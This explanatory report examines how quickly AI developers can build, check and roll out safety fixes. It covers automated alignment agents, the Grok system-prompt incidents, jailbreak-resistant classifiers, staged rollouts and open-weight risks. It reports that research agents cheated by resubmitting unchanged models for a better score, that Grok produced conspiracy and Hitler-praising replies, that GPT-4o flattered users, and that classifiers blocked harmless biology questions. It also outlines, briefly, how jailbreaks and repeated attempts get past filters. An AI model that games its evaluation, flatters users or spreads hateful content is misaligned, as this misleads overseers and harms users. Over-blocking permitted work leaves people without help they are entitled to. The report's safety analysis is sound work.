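| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

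Five agents worked in parallel on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it and submitted the code to a second AI system, which checked it for rule-breaking. The agent then trained a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see it before they tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or look at the test questions.

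The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

**share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)**

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 0.45 of a possible 0.60, or 75%. The researchers combined these shares across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method couldn't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and nothing for another. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

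The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The best methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times the size.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but the comparison favours them in several ways:

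- The human researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.
- For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat.
- Anthropic's summary sets the agents' 85% on deception against a human *average* of 20%. It also puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

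Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960 plus the price of the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The agents proposed and tested many methods, while the researcher proposed one. Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea as a starting point, but this didn't improve the agents' results.

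In another experiment, closer to a commercial update, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This doesn't show that 60 hours of automated work could replace Anthropic's full process, because the agent optimised for the same audit that produced the final score, and production training has to cover far more than ten failures.

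Instruction-following scores also fell with all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The tests were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points, so all ten fixes passed the capability check. The abstract of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, describes general capability as preserved, while the more cautiously titled version uses the phrase "largely preserving".

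### Does automation shorten building or checking?

In this study, automation shortened the building stage and the checks that benchmarks could do. An agent could propose, train and score a method within hours, and the benchmarks took about 30 minutes to run. The effect on a whole update would be smaller. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of its 38-day update, but if building took half that time and automation cut that half to 60 hours, the update would still take 21.5 days.

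Automation helped less with creating the tests. Before the agents started, the researchers inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each candidate benchmark. The agents also needed more than one benchmark. When they worked on prompt injection with only one, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. For the update on distress, OpenAI had to create its tests for emotional reliance and for psychosis and mania after the August model had launched, so an automated researcher would have had nothing to optimise until those tests existed.

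Some checks take a long time because, as Chen and colleagues point out, certain failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and developers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were similar, because testers had to watch what the model did during a task and compare it with what it reported.

Faster building also gives people more to check. The agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for anyone to rerun by hand, and the monitoring system found cheating in 39 of them. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. A higher rank also did not always mean a safer result when the researchers audited four deception methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer, one of the lowest-ranked methods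 scored 8.1, one from the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Four methods are weak evidence, but moving from the middle of the ranking to the top seems to have brought no extra safety on that audit.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the more general objection that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Automated research could therefore contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A developer might then become confident in an unsafe model, even if the AI systems doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone.

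Chen and colleagues partly avoid the problem by choosing failures that already have benchmarks, so they can measure whether a fix works. They accept that their results may not extend to research that is harder to judge. Their checks also relied heavily on related models. Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and monitored them for rule-breaking, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and scored the audits of the small models. Running the checks faster won't reveal any problems that both models miss.

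## How quickly can prompts, filters and routing be changed?

A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and undo the change within hours of noticing a fault. Retraining a safety classifier usually takes weeks. Changing a routing rule means editing a setting, but the company first has to be confident in the model that will receive the requests. None of these changes requires the kind of post-training that OpenAI's update for users in distress required.

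### System prompts: the Grok incidents

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. Faulty instructions for this reply bot caused two public scandals in 2025, and xAI published some of the timings.

The first incident began at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement, which calls the edit unauthorised. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player and another about a picture of a dog.

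Users noticed the same day. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the behaviour, and xAI then restored the earlier prompt. The company's statement gives the time of the edit but not of the reversal. The German technology site heise reported in *Manipulation of the system prompt* that the problem was over "after a few hours".

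xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this edit had bypassed it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review. It also set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. This was the second such episode that year. In February, Grok's prompt had protected Musk and Donald Trump from being named as sources of misinformation, and xAI had blamed an employee who used to work at OpenAI.

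The July incident began at about 11 pm on 7 July, when xAI updated code that ran before the reply bot and accidentally added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt. By the time staff noticed the next morning, Grok was praising Hitler, and it later called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A repost of the full statement, *Groks instructies*, gives the shutdown time as about 3:13 pm. If staff saw the problem in the morning, at least three hours passed before they stopped it.

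To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. They blamed three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The last two read like ordinary style advice, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. But in a thread that already contained hate speech, they encouraged Grok to continue in the same tone.

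The engineers then deleted the old instructions and tested the bot on simulated copies of the threads that had triggered the problem. xAI also added monitoring and new checks before release.

The reforms from May did little to prevent this. They were meant to stop an employee from editing the prompt without review, but in July a change to other code introduced the text. Publishing the prompts didn't help either. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness did not appear in the published history. xAI was updating that history by hand, so it could differ from the prompt the bot was using.

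The cause is also in some doubt. PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed the published prompt to tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* connects the outburst to this edit, which xAI temporarily rolled back. xAI's own explanation covers only the code update. Both could have contributed, since the bot would have received both sets of instructions.

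A *New York Times* analysis, summarised by The Decoder, is the best evidence of how much a prompt can change a model's answers. Reporters applied xAI's prompts from different dates to Grok through the API and asked each version the same 41 political questions. With the 11 July prompt, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, but they still leaned left on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers. A few sentences in a prompt can therefore change a model's apparent opinions within days, though they do not override everything it learned in training.

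Reversing a prompt doesn't always reverse its effects. xAI had removed the bad instructions, but web pages about them were still online. Later in July, the company found that Grok 4, its newest model, would search the web when asked for its surname and find the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI edited the prompt again, and Willison (2025) highlighted a new line that told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis.

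xAI's problem was a lack of checking, and more checking makes prompt edits slower. Anthropic tested its two-sentence instruction for Claude Code for several weeks and still missed the drop in quality. A company that tests every edit so thoroughly loses most of the speed that makes prompts attractive, so it has to decide which edits are risky enough to justify the wait.

### Routing rules

A routing rule determines which model answers a request, so its effectiveness depends on that model. Anthropic sends blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 because it considers that model too limited in biology to give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5 could. Before routing those requests to a different model, the company has to know what that model can do.

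A routing rule also needs a way to recognise which requests to reroute. OpenAI began testing its routing of sensitive conversations, its faster measure for users in distress, only about a week before it released the retrained model.

### How developers build a safety classifier

Anthropic's classifiers come out of a cycle with five steps:

1. **Write the rules.** Staff draw up a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For example, it might allow questions about how vaccines work but block instructions for making a virus more dangerous.
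2. **Generate examples.** An AI model writes large numbers of requests and answers on both sides of the line. It also rewrites them in other languages and styles, including the styles that attackers use.
3. **Train.** The classifier learns to predict which examples break the rules.
4. **Test.** Staff measure missed harm, which is harmful content that gets through, and false alarms, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks. They also try to get past it.
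5. **Release.** The company chooses a threshold and moves users to the new version. If the tests went badly, it returns to the rules or the examples.

The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single way of asking that gets a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% against the same model with classifiers. The classifiers raised the share of real user requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

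People found ways past the safeguards that the automated test had not. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model, and four participants got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The next generation of classifiers, by Cunningham and colleagues, evaluates each answer together with its question. The first classifiers evaluated them separately, so they could miss an answer that was harmful only in context. With the two-stage screening and probes described earlier, the new system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a simpler version that ran one large classifier on every exchange. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, while the older system had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one high-risk weakness.

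These figures come from Anthropic's researchers, and the two systems faced different attackers at different times. The lower cost still matters for the speed of change, because a company that can afford to run several classifiers can add a new one without removing an old one.

### Responding to a new attack

The cycle can be much shorter when a developer only has to stop one new kind of attack. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote many variations on one successful example of each attack strategy, and the researchers trained a classifier on these variations. This reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of attacks that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

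If an attack had worked 24% of the time, these reductions would cut its success rate to 0.1% and 1.6%. That is impressive for one example, but the developer can't train on an attack until someone catches it, and attackers may keep their methods secret. The longest wait may therefore come before the first step of the cycle.

A quick fix aimed at one technique can also hurt ordinary users. Anthropic says the classifier it trained in June 2026 to bring back Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

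### Safety models that read the rules

Some safety models don't need retraining when the rules change. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a written policy as input along with the content to classify. They work through the policy step by step, then return a classification and the reasons for it. A company can add a rule by writing it into the policy, and the model applies it to the next request.

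This removes the second and third steps of the cycle but not the testing. The Grok incidents are a warning, because a safety policy is also a set of instructions to a language model, and a harmless-looking sentence in it may have unexpected effects.

OpenAI tested the models on questions that each came with several policies, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about every policy. The models beat the much larger reasoning version of GPT-5. But OpenAI also says that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better on complicated risks.

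Having a model read a policy for every request is also slow and takes a lot of computing. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might be a problem and passes it to a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing in some of its launches. A policy-reading model makes most sense as a first response while a company trains a classifier that needs less computing, or for rules that change too often for training to keep up.

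### The revision of Fable 5's biology classifier

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its biology classifier blocked almost every biology question. The company's tests had suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the launch by weeks or months, so it released the model for other uses and accepted that biologists would be frustrated.

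Biology classifiers are hard to make precise because dangerous and valuable work often look the same. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated the toxic parts of snake venom. A malicious user can describe a weapon in the language of either project, and a classifier has to tell them apart from the text alone.

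Anthropic announced the revised classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks of that time. The revision took several weeks. People had to rewrite the rules and collect experts' comments, and faster chips would not have shortened that work.

After the update, Fable 5 could answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more support. But requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It planned to give verified professionals separate access.

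The 85% fall in biology requests sent to the weaker model comes from Anthropic's own tests across its products. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish the share of harmful requests that got through before or after the change. Without those figures, readers can't tell how much the change affected safety.

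### What a wider safety margin costs

An example with invented numbers shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose a classifier checks one million biology requests, of which 200 are harmful. Two formulas give the number of mistakes:

**harmful requests missed = harmful requests × (1 − detection rate)**

**harmless requests blocked = harmless requests × false-alarm rate**

The developer can choose among three settings of the same classifier. With a wider safety margin, it blocks requests that look less and less suspicious:

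| Safety margin | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 0.1% | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Medium | 97% | 0.5% | 6 | about 5,000 |
| Wide | 99% | 3% | 2 | about 30,000 |

Moving from the narrow margin to the medium one stops 14 more harmful requests and blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or about 290 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from medium to wide stops only four more and blocks another 25,000, or 6,250 for each. The second step makes sense only if missing a harmful request is at least 6,250 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Many people would accept that trade-off to stop a request that could help someone build a biological weapon, but almost nobody would accept it to stop a rude joke.

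With the wide margin, 198 of the roughly 30,200 blocked requests are harmful, or fewer than one in 150. A student whose question triggers the classifier is therefore almost certainly innocent, and closing her account over a single block would be unfair.

Now suppose users complain and the developer goes back from the wide margin to the medium one. False alarms fall by 83%, nearly as much as in Anthropic's revision, and the engineers only have to change one number. But the classifier now misses six harmful requests, three times as many as before. Retraining could produce a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests better, with the same fall in false alarms and still only two misses. We therefore can't tell from the fall in false alarms alone whether the developer changed the margin or improved the classifier.

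Anthropic says its revision is of the second kind, because the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. It also says the boundary has moved towards the harmful side. If both are true, the effect on how much harm the classifier misses depends on which change was larger.

The safety margin can also limit what a jailbreak unlocks, which the table does not show. With a wide margin, an attacker who makes a request look slightly safer than it is may unlock only requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far they get past the classifier, and it calls this kind minor. A more serious jailbreak reaches a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic rated all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

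Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier. But a 99% detection rate gives less protection than it seems to against a patient attacker, especially one who needs only one useful answer.

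### Why Anthropic held back new models

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

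Johnson's headline and opening combine this pause with another delay Amodei announced in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the six-week delay applies to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, which the company postponed mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* gives the new start as January instead of November. Amodei did not say how many weeks the pause in releases would last, which depends on when the classifiers are good enough.

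The decision differs from Anthropic's in June, when it launched Fable 5 with an unusually wide margin instead of waiting. In the quoted explanation, Amodei doesn't say why the company couldn't do the same again. One possible reason is that a wide margin works best when the dangerous subject is easy to separate from what most customers want. Anthropic could block nearly all biology and still sell a model for programming. If a new model were much better at hacking, blocking everything that resembled hacking would also block a lot of ordinary debugging, as the June classifier already did on a smaller scale.

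Preparing such safeguards takes staff as well as time. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. A request that a classifier misses can do more harm when the model is more capable, so the same classifier may be good enough for one model but not for the next.

Outsiders can't confirm how long the pause lasted or which models it affected. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. But these were updates to existing models, and the pause may have applied only to newer ones or started later. The commentary also argues that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. That is a fair objection to using the pause as evidence of restraint,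 although a company has little commercial reason to invent a weakness in its own filters.

The biology revision is the closest published guide to how long the repair might take, but it was an easier task. Anthropic spent several weeks reducing false alarms for a model that was already protected by a very wide margin. Catching more harmful requests to a stronger model without blocking much of its ordinary use could take considerably longer.

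## How does a change reach users worldwide, and how is it undone?

In the few cases with published dates, developers took between about one day and two weeks to move all users to a new version or back to an old one. Copying the files takes minutes. Developers probably spend most of the remaining time replacing the running copies a few at a time and watching how the new version behaves before moving more users to it.

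### How a staged rollout works

Large online services seldom switch everyone to a new version at once. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, recommends trying each change on a small part of the service for a limited time. A staged rollout usually goes like this:

1. Engineers load the new version onto a few servers, the canary, and send them a small share of the traffic, such as 5%. The other servers keep running the old version.
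2. They compare the two groups on measures such as failed requests and response times.
3. If the results are similar, they increase the share in steps and compare again at each one.
4. If the new version does worse, they pause and send its traffic back to the old version, which they have kept ready.

Suppose a new version has a fault that makes 20% of its requests fail, and the company takes two hours to notice. If the service handles one million requests an hour and the new version has been released everywhere, 400,000 requests fail. If the company has sent only 5% of requests to the new version, which is called a canary release, 20,000 fail, or 1% of the total.

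The canary has to run long enough to receive a representative mix of requests. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a test in the middle of the night may miss them. Google also advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping tests can contaminate each other's results. A company that wants to make five changes and test each for a day therefore needs five days. It could bundle them into one release, but it would then be harder to tell which change caused a problem.

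Canary releases have a good record in ordinary software. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley). *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains that Google has seen releases cause so many outages that it now assumes every new release may contain a bug.

Language models are harder to monitor automatically than ordinary web services, which often return an error code that a program can count when they fail. A model that gives terrible advice returns no error code, so the company has to judge the text or rely on users' reactions.

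If the old version stays loaded on chips, engineers can roll back by redirecting traffic, but those chips can't do other work in the meantime. If it's only on disk, engineers have to load it again before they can redirect traffic.

### Copying one trillion parameters

The time needed to copy a model depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

**copying time = size in bits ÷ bits per second**

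A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one trillion bytes, or eight trillion bits. A 100-gigabit link carries 100 billion bits per second, so copying the model takes 80 seconds. Real transfers take somewhat longer because the link carries other traffic and disk speed can limit the transfer.

Each server that has received the model can pass it on to another, which doubles the number of copies every 80 seconds. One copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, or about 13 minutes. A faulty copy could spread the same way. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that prevents this during reinforcement learning, when servers constantly receive new weights. A server can send weights to others only after it has successfully generated text with them.

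Engineers can send a model much faster inside a data centre by using many links at once. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports a transfer of a model this size from 256 training chips to 128 serving chips in 1.3 seconds, which requires at least the combined capacity of 62 of the links in the example. Existing software takes tens to hundreds of seconds, according to the paper.

When the network is fast enough, other steps take longer than the transfer. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), sending 260 gigabytes of weights took about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine. Gathering the weights from the training chips, converting them to the right format and loading them took longer. The model also had to stop generating text during each update.

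### Why the full rollout takes hours or days

Loading a large model takes minutes. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured load times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with over 400 billion. Updating the weights requires reloading the whole model.

Much of that time is spent on work other than moving data. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) breaks down the 74.3 seconds that a 7-billion-parameter model took to start. Loading the weights took 6.9 seconds and compiling code for the chip took 24.4. Most of the rest went into starting programs and working out how much memory was available. Yuan and colleagues used better software to cut startup time by a factor of up to 7.2 for some models.

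Loading would still take only minutes if the company could replace every copy at the same moment. But the old copies are busy serving users, so the pace depends on spare capacity:

**replacement time = (number of copies ÷ copies replaced at once) × time per batch**

A company might run 1,000 copies of a model and have enough spare chips for another 50. Engineers load the new version onto the spare chips, which takes five minutes, and test it for five more. They then direct new conversations to it and wait 30 minutes for conversations on 50 of the old copies to end. The chips that ran those old copies are then used for the next batch. Replacing all 1,000 copies takes 20 batches of 40 minutes, or 13 hours and 20 minutes. With twice as many spare chips, it would take half as long.

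The 30-minute wait is there because switching versions mid-conversation causes problems. The server's stored results for the text so far come from the old weights and don't fit the new ones. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that deletes these results whenever new weights arrive. A public service could do the same, but it would then have to reprocess every open conversation from the beginning. An agent halfway through a long task might also start behaving differently. If the company lets agents finish on the old version instead, some old copies may have to keep running for hours.

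Different chips add more work. Anthropic says that any change to its serving system needs careful validation on every platform and configuration.

Hardware also fails during rollouts, and engineers have to distinguish these failures from faults in the new version. In *TENT*, Ren, Qin and colleagues (2026) counted 382 failures in one month at a financial technology company's data centre, or about 13 a day, with an average repair time of 160 minutes.

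The checks between stages may take the longest. If the company in the example watches its canary for 24 hours and pauses for another 12 hours once half the traffic has moved, the rollout takes just over two days. Copying takes 13 minutes, less than half a percent of that time.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI published enough dates about its sycophantic GPT-4o update that the episode can be divided into the five stages. Several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

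The sequence of events comes from OpenAI's longer account:

| Date | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | OpenAI rolled out the faulty update | Spreading the original change |
| Friday 25 to Sunday 27 April | Staff monitored use and feedback for two days | Detecting |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model fell short and chose to act | Deciding |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm | Building and spreading a temporary fix |
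| Monday 28 to about Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI moved users back to the previous version over about 24 hours | Spreading the rollback, with checks on the way |

About four days passed between the end of the rollout and the end of the rollback, and detection took about half of that time. OpenAI had little to build, and it doesn't say how long it tested the prompt edit. It says the rollback took 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

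OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before launch, much like a canary release, and the update passed. The company measured which answers users liked, and people often like flattery. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

A slower rollout might have limited the harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If all of them had used GPT-4o, holding the update at 5% for the two days of monitoring would have limited exposure to about 25 million people. That many users would surely have produced enough complaints, but someone would still have had to connect them to the update while the ratings suggested it was a success.

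After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the rolled-back update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

Four months later, Anthropic had a similar problem with detection, although its models' weights had not changed. In August and early September 2025, three faults in its serving software made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic later published the dates:

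| Fault | Began | Who was affected | Corrected on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers meant for very long texts | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix began on 4 September, complete by 16 September |
| A faulty setting on Google's chips produced wrong words | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
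| New code triggered a compiler bug on Google's chips | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault grew after 29 August, when Anthropic made an unrelated change to how it spread traffic across its servers. The change accidentally sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour came two days later.

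An error in a small share of requests can still reach many people. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who made 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. But the errors clustered, because later requests in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had a much higher error rate than average.

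The third fault shows how hard such problems can be to trace. Google's chips ran parts of the calculation at different levels of precision, and those parts sometimes gave different results for which word was most likely. As a result, the most likely word could be dropped from the list of candidates. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August its engineers rewrote the code and deleted the workaround because they thought they had removed the cause. That exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

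Anthropic gives several reasons why its benchmarks, safety tests and canary groups did not reveal the faults quickly. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its test scores barely changed. The scores also varied too much between runs. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read the conversations that had gone wrong. Because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not seem to have a common cause.

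Anthropic could act fast once it knew which change to undo. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records at 18:30 UTC on 12 September that one of the faults also affected Opus 3. An entry ten minutes later reported that Anthropic had put measures in place against every cause it had found. The misrouted requests took longer to correct because engineers had to write new routing code and roll it out on three platforms.

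Deciding to undo a change can also be the slowest stage. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers, because long waits had made the program look frozen. Users soon complained that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Although editing a default takes almost no time, the company didn't restore the higher one until 7 April, 34 days after lowering it. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model less intelligent.

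### Why copies diverge

Some people may still be using an older version even after a developer finishes a rollout. Cloud platforms that resell a model often get changes later than the developer's own apps. Fable 5, for example, returned to Anthropic's apps before it returned to those platforms. The delay can also protect customers, since the two faults on Google's chips never reached the cloud platforms.

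Business customers may also fix a version, which means asking the API for a particular release instead of the latest, because an update can break software they have already tested. A bank that uses a model to sort complaints might have checked it on thousands of examples, and it would have to repeat those checks for a new release. Because customers fix different versions, the developer has to serve several at once. Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected, or may have affected, five models.

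Customers who stay on a specific version of a model can be left with a known problem. If the developer corrects a safety fault through post-training, these customers benefit only when they switch versions or the developer retires the old one. A new classifier can reach them sooner because it is separate from the model's weights. Staying on one version also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Customers who had chosen Haiku 3.5 were still affected by the compiler bug, which was in the software that ran the model.

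Models are harder to update on the networks that some government agencies keep disconnected from the internet. The developer can't see how the model behaves or install a new version remotely, so someone has to bring in the files, and the agency's staff have to inspect and install them. No developer seems to have published how long this takes, but it probably depends much more on the approval process than on the size of the files. A rollback would need the same approvals unless the agency had kept the old version and the authority to restore it.

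Partners that hold a copy of the weights can cause similar delays. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that contracts require such partners to carry out the developer's decisions to restrict a model.

### Why developers can't withdraw open weights

The developer of an open-weight model can delete the download page and ask other sites to remove their copies, but this doesn't affect the files people already have. Even a trillion-parameter model takes only about two and a quarter hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. If someone discovers a dangerous ability the day after release, the model may by then be on thousands of machines. Users can also retrain the model or store it at lower precision, and these altered versions spread under other names.

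The same is true of stolen weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from most of their proposals and advise developers to keep control of access to dangerous models.

Running a very large model is harder than downloading it. Just storing a trillion parameters at one byte each takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most organisations that want to run such a model for many users will rent chips from a cloud company. O'Brien and colleagues therefore see cloud companies as a second point of control, which could check the identity of large customers and shut down harmful uses. But a cloud company may not know what its customers are running, and it has no power over people with their own chips. Smaller models fit on a single machine, so this approach would do little to prevent their misuse.

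Open weights can also make closed models harder to protect. In one of the paper's imagined scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to develop ways around a more capable model's filters. The more capable model's developer can't fix the weaknesses fast enough and has to take the model offline.

### From limits on users to a full shutdown

When a developer does control access, it can choose from a wide range of restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues call them deployment corrections and sort them into five groups. The table adds typical costs for the people and businesses that depend on the model:

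| Correction | Examples | Cost to dependent users |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain accounts, or allow only approved ones | Innocent users may lose access or have to wait for approval |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Automated tools stop partway through a job |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the texts that the model accepts, or stop customers from retraining it | Long prompts fail, and some products lose features |
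| Limits on use | Ban high-stakes applications or the use of outside tools | Affected businesses need another model or have to do the work by hand |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power or delete the weights | Every product without a substitute stops working |

The developer can combine these measures. In another of the paper's scenarios, political groups use agents to destabilise a small country. The developer caps hourly prompts for most customers but exempts emergency services and energy companies. The cap slows the attackers but also interrupts ordinary businesses that run the same kind of agent.

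A shutdown has the most serious consequences, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many businesses could have come to depend on either. Removing a model that hospitals and banks have used for a year would be much harder.

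The paper advises developers to reduce the harm by agreeing in advance with important customers on a substitute, such as an earlier model, simpler software or human staff. But an earlier model may have the same dangerous flaw, and staff may have forgotten how to do the work. The paper also says that in some areas it may be safer not to rely on AI at all.

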